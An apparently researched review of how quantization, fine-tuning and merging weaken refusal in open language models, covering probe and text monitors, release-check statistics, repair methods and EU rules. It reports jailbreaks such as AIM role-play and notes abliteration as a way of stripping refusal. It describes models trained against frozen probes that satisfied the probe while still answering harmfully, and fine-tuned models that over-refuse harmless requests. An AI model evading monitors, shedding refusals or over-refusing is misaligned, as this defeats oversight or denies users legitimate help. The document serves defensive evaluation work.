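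Before that last step, Yang, Yan and colleagues had read the top 20 words from the models' internal states during their answers and counted those that named harmful goals or means. The versions with a harmful past had more of them on average, but the largest gap was about 0.1 words out of 20. A gap that small can show up when a matched pair of models is compared on 800 prompts, but it is too small to judge a single downloaded model that has no matched version.

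### The attention cache

To produce a new token, an attention layer compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the earlier tokens' value vectors. The software stores the keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations this cache takes up most of the memory, so operators often store it in fewer bits, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

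Operators usually check such a change by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* shows that this check can miss lost refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had previously refused. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1's perplexity rose sharply, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one standard 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with another.

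The paper gives a geometric explanation, in which perplexity depends on the whole state but refusal depends on only a few directions. If those directions have a hundredth of the average energy per dimension, the same amount of rounding noise in every dimension gives them a hundredth of the average signal-to-noise ratio.

The amount of quantization noise depends on how the channels, which are the individual entries of the key and value vectors, are scaled. The simplest method uses one set of evenly spaced values for all channels in a layer, so the channel with the widest range sets the spacing. Suppose one channel spans 30 and the others span 1. Three bits give seven steps, each 4.3 wide, so the narrow channels lose nearly all their detail. If every channel has its own scale, the steps in the narrow channels are only 0.14 wide.

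The diagnostic, per-channel reduction or PCR, tests whether this finer scale rescues refusal at the most sensitive layer:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with a scale per channel) / (refusals lost with one shared scale)

In Mistral-7B it was 77%, which suggests that refusal there depends on small channels that lost precision because of the wide ones. A low value suggests that refusal depends on the wide channels themselves, so a finer scale won't help and the operator should keep that layer at full precision. In some models the damage is also spread over many layers. In Yi-1.5-9B, compressing the cache of a single layer never removed more than 23.5% of refusals, but it removed over 10% for 33 of the 48 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, compressing the cache of the first layer alone removed 68.8%.

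PCR identified the right repair in all nine main models and in one from a family not used to develop it, and the repairs recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. That is the best record on unseen models of any method here, but PCR counts lost refusals under two kinds of rounding rather than predicting them from internal states. The 20 prompts in its description cover only the last step. To find the sensitive layer, the operator first compresses each layer separately and tests it on at least 50 prompts, or at least 1,400 answers for a model with 28 layers. Fifty answers with the whole cache compressed would be enough to show whether refusal had collapsed, and PCR is useful after that for choosing a repair.

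In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou add that a model's type depends on how its developers trained it after pretraining, not on its architecture. If so, a cache format that is safe for one model may not be safe for another with the same architecture.

### A rival that reads only the answers

Kadadekar, whose internal measurements could not tell dangerous quantized copies from the rest, had more success with the wording of refusals. A chat model tends to refuse in stock phrases, and copies that had lost refusals opened their answers in more varied ways. The Refusal Template Stability Index, or RTSI, combines four features: the share of answers with the most common opening, the rate of unique openings, the entropy of the openings (how evenly they are spread), and the average length of a refusal. For each copy,

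RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of one feature's change from the original model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the copies. Each weight w is proportional to that feature's correlation with lost refusal.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 compressed copies, including all ten dangerous ones, and left the other 23 in a low-risk group. (The tenth dangerous copy is a 2-bit Mistral-7B whose quality fell by slightly more than the limit for a "hidden danger".) Of the 12 other flagged copies, a few had lost both quality and refusals, so flagging them was correct. The table compares the index with single measurements that leave about as many copies in the low-risk group.

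| Screen | Dangerous copies flagged | Copies left as low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| RTSI | 10 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in unique openings | 9 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in refusal rate | 8 of 10 | 22 of 45 |
| Change in most common opening's share | 7 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in entropy of openings | 6 of 10 | 23 of 45 |

Kadadekar set the weights, scales and cutoff on the same 45 copies used for testing, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on new copies. Leaving out one copy at a time and refitting gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed, and other copies of the same model remained in the fitting data. Even without these problems, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The advantage over counting unique openings comes from one copy, the 2-bit Mistral.

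The third row is odd because Kadadekar defined the dangerous copies by a fall in refusal of at least 10 points. Ranking copies by their change in refusal should therefore find all ten, unless many others changed even more. The baseline presumably counts refusals differently. In any case, computing RTSI requires the copy's answers to harmful requests, and anyone who has those answers can count the refusals directly.

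### Monitors before and after harmless fine-tuning

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared internal and text-based methods on a slightly different task, recognising harmful answers after the model has written them. They fitted probes on the states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested them on 829 of that model's answers to jailbreaks. The text monitors were a 7B model they had fine-tuned for the task and Qwen3Guard, a 4B model built for moderation. They set each threshold to flag 5% of safe answers.

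| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average state | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Probe on the highest 16-token average | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned 7B text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% |

The text monitors were more accurate than the probes, and their thresholds held up better. The thresholds were set using only 51 safe answers, which may explain some of the probes' extra false alarms. But the probes need much less computation. Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the 16-token probe.

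The researchers then tested whether a monitor can make up for refusals lost in fine-tuning. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct extra preference training for safety and fine-tuned it on a cleaned version of Alpaca. Average harmful compliance under two jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 50.0%. When they substituted a refusal for every answer the 16-token probe flagged, compliance fell to 4.2%, and over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

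This recovery is impressive, but it isn't evidence that a probe survives fine-tuning, because the probe was never applied to the fine-tuned model's states. Guan, Chen and Pan ran each finished conversation through the unmodified 32B model and applied the probe there. The probe therefore worked like a text monitor that required running a 32B model, and it lost its compute advantage. Text monitors also did about as well as the probe in a similar test on a 1.5B model. Compliance under the two jailbreaks was 2.2% and 1.6% with Qwen3Guard blocking, compared with 2.2% and 3.5% with the probe.

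The same experiments show that a simple behavioural test, counting refusals on plain harmful requests, can miss lost refusal. After the Alpaca training, the safety-trained 14B model's compliance with plain harmful requests rose only from 0.3% to 1.0%, but its compliance under AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, rose from 6.7% to 86.9%. An internal measurement that detected this damage from plain requests alone would be useful, but Guan, Chen and Pan did not look for one. Adding a few jailbreaks to the behavioural test would also have caught the damage.

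### Versions of one model and different models

Internal measurements work best for ranking fine-tuned versions of a single model. The strongest case is still Cao and colleagues' models, where retention at the template's last token closely tracked the loss of refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) has a similar but coarser result for harmful fine-tuning. Across five models, the average probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and the harmfulness direction turned by 54° on average. With a defence that kept much of the refusal, the direction turned by only 20°.

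A simple model explains why the same measurements fail between models. Suppose a model refuses when a request's score along some direction exceeds a cutoff t, and harmful requests have scores with mean m and standard deviation σ. Then

refusal rate = Φ((m − t)/σ)

Internal measurements estimate m and σ, but the cutoff t depends on what the later layers do with the score. If two models have identical internal scores, with m = 6 and σ = 2, the one with its cutoff at 3 refuses 93% of harmful requests and the one with its cutoff at 6 refuses half. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in the J-space study look like such a pair. If fine-tuning lowers m from 6 to 4 in the first model without changing the cutoff, refusal falls to 69% along with the internal score.

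The ranking therefore works as long as a modification mainly changes the scores. In DarkIdol, the scores seem to have stayed the same while the later steps changed. Quantization can also have this effect, or it can change the scores too little to affect refusal. For example, some of Kaya's copies shifted along the refusal direction without a significant change in compliance. Which token is measured also matters. At the request's last token, separation usually survives the loss of refusal, so a high score there can't be used to tell whether a model refuses.

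Even for versions of one model, the relationship between an internal score and the refusal rate has to be calibrated on versions whose refusal rates are already known. None of these studies showed that a rule for an internal score, fixed in advance and applied to modified copies of models that were not used to set it, worked better than counting refusals.

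## Designing a release check

No internal score has yet proved better than counting refusals, so a release check should be based mainly on a model's answers. Internal measurements can help by showing what kind of damage made a model refuse less and whether an existing monitor still works. Nobody has tested such a check from start to finish, but the experiments on modified models show what it would need.

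### Decisions to make in advance

The tester should first choose the last version that went through full safety testing as the original model for the comparison. This may not be the model the modifier started from, because many public models are built on other people's modified versions. If five successive modifications each raise harmful compliance by 4 points, every copy is within 5 points of its immediate parent, but the last is 20 points worse than the original.

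The prompt set should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound alarming. Jailbreaks are needed because a fine-tuned model can refuse nearly all plain harmful requests and still comply with a simple role-play jailbreak. The harmless requests measure over-refusal. Requests that the original model only just refuses are also worth adding, because those refusals are the most likely to fail. The tester should report them separately, because including them in the total would overstate the overall loss of refusals.

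Choosing the tolerated loss, or margin, requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from statistics. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, a 5-percentage-point rise in harmful compliance means 50 more harmful answers a day. That might be tolerable for insulting jokes but not for weapons, so the margin can differ by category. For the worst categories, the tester can require zero harmful answers in the test. Even then, a copy that gives none in 300 prompts could still answer about 1% of such prompts harmfully.

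The tester also has to hold constant everything besides the model that could change the result, including the software, the chat template, the length limit and the grader. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Refusal graders are also unreliable. The three judge models in *Safety Direction Adapter* all agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers, and relying on a single judge could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss. To find out how far to trust the grader, the tester can have people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

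### Running the comparison

The tester gives the original and the copy the same prompts and compares their answers prompt by prompt. As in Kaya's study, this gives the shift (the net change in the rate of harmful answers) and the churn (the share of prompts whose result changed). To check for over-refusal, the tester makes the same comparison but counts refusals of harmless requests instead of harmful answers.

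A null control, meaning a near-identical build such as an 8-bit copy, should go through the same test. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the harm label on up to 10% of prompts with almost no shift, so that many changed labels are not a warning by themselves. If this control fails, the test probably has too few prompts or an inconsistent grader. An abliterated copy can serve as the opposite control, since a useful check must reject it.

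For the internal part of the check, the tester computes retention with frozen probes at the last tokens of the request and the template, then refits any probe that fails. If a live monitor uses one of the frozen probes, the tester should also check whether the monitor needs a new threshold.

All of this has to be done on the exact file that will be released. Singh made GPTQ and AWQ copies of the same models using five sets of sample text. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample text reversed which method scored higher.

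Each safety requirement should be able to block the release on its own, because in an averaged score, a gain in arithmetic could offset a drop in refusals of harmful requests. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working release check for customer-support software that combines quality, cost and speed into one score but blocks the release if there is a policy violation, whatever the score. When Maiorano removed key safety instructions from the prompt, the share of outputs that complied with policy fell by more than 90 percentage points, and the check blocked the release.

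### Reading the results together

The table shows what the main combinations would suggest. "Kept" and "reduced" refer to harm separation as the frozen probes measure it.

| Answers | At the request's last token | At the template's last token | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the margins | Kept | Kept | No sign of damage | Pass |
| Within the margins | Kept | Reduced | Refusals may be easier to break | Test more jailbreaks and weakly refused requests |
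| More harmful compliance | Kept | Reduced | Disconnection | Repair refusal |
| More harmful compliance | Kept | Kept | A change in later processing, or a different template or software | Check the set-up, then repair |
| More harmful compliance | Reduced, but a refit probe works | Either | The signal has moved and refusal has weakened | Repair refusal and replace the monitor's probe |
| More harmful compliance | Reduced, and a refit probe fails too | Either | Possible erasure, or general damage | Go back to the original, or repeat broad safety training |
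| Less harmful compliance, more over-refusal | Kept | Either | The copy refuses more of everything | Fail it on over-refusal |

The third row is the pattern Cao and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless data. The second row justifies more testing but not rejection, because some of their Gemma models lost more than half of the separation at the template's last token and still refused nearly as often as before. The cut-off for "reduced" has to come from earlier builds of the same model. Without such builds, the internal results can help explain a failure, but they shouldn't take precedence over the model's answers.

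### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose a tester runs 100 harmful prompts. The copy alone answers eight of them harmfully and the original alone answers three, so the shift is +5 points and the churn is 11%. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, gives a p-value of 0.23, and the tester reports no significant difference. But with n prompts, a 90% interval for the shift is

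shift ± 1.645 √[(churn − shift²)/n]

which here runs from about −0.4 to +10.4 points. The data are compatible with no change and also with a copy that gives ten more harmful answers per hundred requests.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the copy differs from the original by at least the margin m, and the copy passes if the data rule this out. The standard method, TOST, uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the copy is worse by m or more and the other to rule out that it is better by m or more. At the usual 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

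Too little data makes it harder for a copy to pass this kind of test. If the whole interval lies above the margin, the loss is larger than the tester was willing to accept. If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more prompts. The tester should set the maximum number of prompts beforehand, because adding prompts until the copy passes gives a bad copy several chances to pass.

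Singh estimates the number of prompts a paired test needs from the churn p_d and the margin m:

n = [(z₁₋α + z₁₋β) √p_d / m]²

The first z-value, 1.645, limits the chance of wrongly passing a copy to 5%. The second, 0.842, stands for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a copy that has not really changed. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen copy had churn of 18%, and so did one of Singh's comparisons. With a 5-point margin,

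n = (2.487 × 0.424 / 0.05)² ≈ 446 prompts

With a 2-point margin it is 2,783. The table gives other cases, all assuming no true difference between the models.

| Churn | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124 | 773 | 3,092 |
| 10% | 248 | 1,546 | 6,183 |
| 18% | 446 | 2,783 | 11,129 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Any real difference between the copy and the original also raises the number, because the test then has to distinguish that difference from the margin. If the copy is really 2 points worse and churn is 18%, it takes about 1,240 prompts to show that the copy is less than 5 points worse.

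These sample sizes are too small for the full two-sided test, which is how Singh presents them. Each one-sided test succeeds 80% of the time, so when there is no true difference, both succeed only 60% of the time. Raising that 60% to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which gives 617 prompts for a 5-point margin and 3,854 for a 2-point margin.

A release check needs only one-sided tests, so the smaller numbers apply. It has to rule out a large rise in harmful compliance and, separately, a large rise in over-refusal. Requiring a copy to pass several such tests makes a good copy more likely to fail, without making it easier for a bad one to pass. With three independent tests at 80% power, an unchanged copy would pass all three only about half the time, so it is worth planning for more than 80% power in each test.

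A copy can fail the check even when the test uses enough prompts. Kaya ran 562 prompts on the 4-bit Qwen copy, more than the 446 in the table, and found a shift of +6.2 points. The interval is 3.3 to 9.1, so the copy would not pass with a 5-point margin.

The formula also treats the prompts as independent. Forty rewordings of one request carry less information than forty different requests.

### What published claims of equivalence report

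Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records of benchmark results. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had equal scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Most of these evaluations were also too small to show whether a copy matched the original. Among quantized copies made by the public, 4.9% were demonstrably within 2 points of the original and 26.5% were demonstrably different, leaving about two thirds undecided. Among newer copies from one professional vendor, 17.2% were demonstrably within 2 points and 6.1% were demonstrably different, leaving more than three quarters undecided.

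Singh then audited 17 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, drawn from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documents. One did not qualify, and none of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a figure that the publisher had measured afterwards. None released item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim, though three did so for other tasks.

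Five of the 16 sources reported too little to assess their sample sizes, but only one of the other 11 fell below Singh's approximate requirement for a 2-point margin. The bigger problem was the lack of a stated standard and of the data someone else would need to apply one. Singh doesn't say that any of the claims is false, and 16 sources are too few to represent the whole field.

The audit measured accuracy, not refusal, but Singh's proposed reporting standard would suit both. A publisher would state the margin, run the paired test, report churn alongside the net change, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the individual results. For harmful prompts, the publisher could release the labels without the answers.

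### Repairs after a failed check

A few safety examples may be the easiest repair, since ten were enough in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Researchers have also developed repairs for models about to be compressed and for models downloaded from unknown sources.

Tan and colleagues built theirs, Q-realign, into the quantization step. They first fit a linear probe in each layer of the original chat model. When they later quantize a fine-tuned version to 8 bits, they adjust the scaling and clipping of its numbers with two goals. For harmless prompts, each layer's output should stay close to its value before quantization. For harmful prompts, the settings should minimise

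loss = log(1 + e^−(w · h + b))

which falls as the state h moves further onto the probe's harmful side.

The test used versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca with between 0 and 20% harmful examples mixed in. The repair cut the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 7.6%, while the best rival method cut it to 12.7%. MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point, and the repair took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. These figures don't show whether the repaired models also refused more harmless requests.

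After such a repair, the probe is no longer an independent check, because training can push a model's states across the probe's boundary without changing what the model does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) demonstrates this with an abliterated Llama 3 model and an early Mistral chat model, both trained with a probe's score as the only safety signal. When the probe was frozen, the models soon scored well on it but still gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became much less common, and newly fitted probes could still detect harm about as well as before.

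Q-realign reduced harmful answers even though its probes were frozen, possibly because it adjusts only the quantization settings and so has fewer ways to satisfy a probe without changing the model's behaviour. Still, the evidence that it works comes from the model's answers, and any later internal check should use a probe that the repair didn't use.

The models trained against updated probes also rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of them explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A check that only counts refusals would mark this harmless answer as a failure, so the grader should look for harmful help instead.

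*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repairs a model after quantization. It gives the same prompts to the original and the quantized copy, then uses preference training to make the copy favour the original's answers over its own. It updates only the weights that matter most to those answers. The table shows the results for a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before quantization, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests.

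| Share of weights updated | Harmful requests answered | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Ordinary preference training on the same kind of data worked about as well but took roughly three times as long. The safety gain therefore seems to come from the original model's answers, with weight selection mainly saving time. The repair was less complete at lower precision, leaving 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. Much of the initial damage may have come from fine-tuning rather than rounding, because the quantization method behind the 42.2% figure also trains an adapter. For AWQ, which trains no adapter, Chen and colleagues kept the most important weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest. This returned the model to about its original level under an attack that varies how the software picks each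 token.

Both of these repairs need some work on each copy. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a patch that its makers extract once from an original chat model and then add to any fine-tuned version of it. If v is a harm direction of length 1, the patch changes each matrix W that writes to the residual stream by

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

so the matrix writes more strongly along v. This is abliteration in reverse, usually at a fifth of full strength for the small models. In the table, the safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests answered, and the acceptance score is the percentage of harmless requests answered. Both are averages over several benchmarks.

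| Model family | Safety: original | Safety: fine-tuned | Safety: patched | Acceptance: original | Acceptance: fine-tuned | Acceptance: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

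The patch worked best on the small Llama models, which had become less safe. The fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B models were on average as safe as the original but refused far more harmless requests, and the patch made this slightly worse. It also improved their resistance to requests for cyberattacks by 9 points, so the patch would look like an improvement on a check that measures only harmful compliance, despite the extra refusals of harmless requests.

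The averages don't show that three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models got worse overall with the patch, by 1 to 2 points on a score that also included general knowledge. SafetyLock, a rival method that adds a direction while the model runs, raised the safety score by 5.8 points but lowered acceptance by 13.8. RESTA, another rival method, raised safety by 5.9 points and acceptance by 1.6. The judges disagreed often enough that differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

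The researchers also tested whether the refusal direction could show which models needed the patch. Among the small Llama models, the cosine similarity between a model's refusal direction and the original model's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but it was only weakly related to how much the model had deteriorated and did not predict how much the patch would help. They advise against using this similarity to decide whether to deploy a model.

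Repairing a model modifies it, so the repaired model has to go through the whole check again, ideally with prompts that were not used in the repair.

### Who has to retest a modified model

In the European Union, the answer depends mostly on who made the change. The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* came with a statement that its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

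Under this chapter, a company must reassess a model if a change, such as further training that materially alters the model's capabilities or tendencies, materially undermines its earlier case that the risks are acceptable. If the company made the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must finish a full risk assessment first. That assessment must test the safeguards, including against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Between full assessments, companies must run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they set in their safety frameworks.

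A company can skip some requirements, such as outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks of capability, within a "negligible margin of error" that the chapter doesn't quantify. A compressed copy that refused fewer harmful requests but was just as capable could meet this condition, because the benchmarks don't test refusal. Another condition excludes known differences in safeguards that would materially raise the risk, but a company that hasn't tested refusal may not know of any.

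Under the chapter, evaluators should have access to a model's activations "as appropriate", which allows internal measurements but does not require them. The chapter lists large enough samples and measured statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation. It covers narrower risks than most refusal tests, so a model that started to help with bank robberies would probably not trigger a reassessment. The risks it covers include weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model.

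Different rules apply to anyone else who modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when they take on a provider's duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Those duties cover only the modification and mainly involve documenting the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. This threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the developer's own later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however little computation it uses.

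A third of the original computation is a very large amount for a modifier. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives a fallback of a third of 10²³ operations for models without systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,600 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than 1/400,000 of the fallback. Runs of about that size weakened refusal in most of the models Cao and colleagues trained. Ordinary quantization and merging involve little or no training, so they also fall below the threshold. Someone who publishes a 4-bit copy or a small fine-tune of an open model therefore has no duty under these guidelines to test whether it still refuses.
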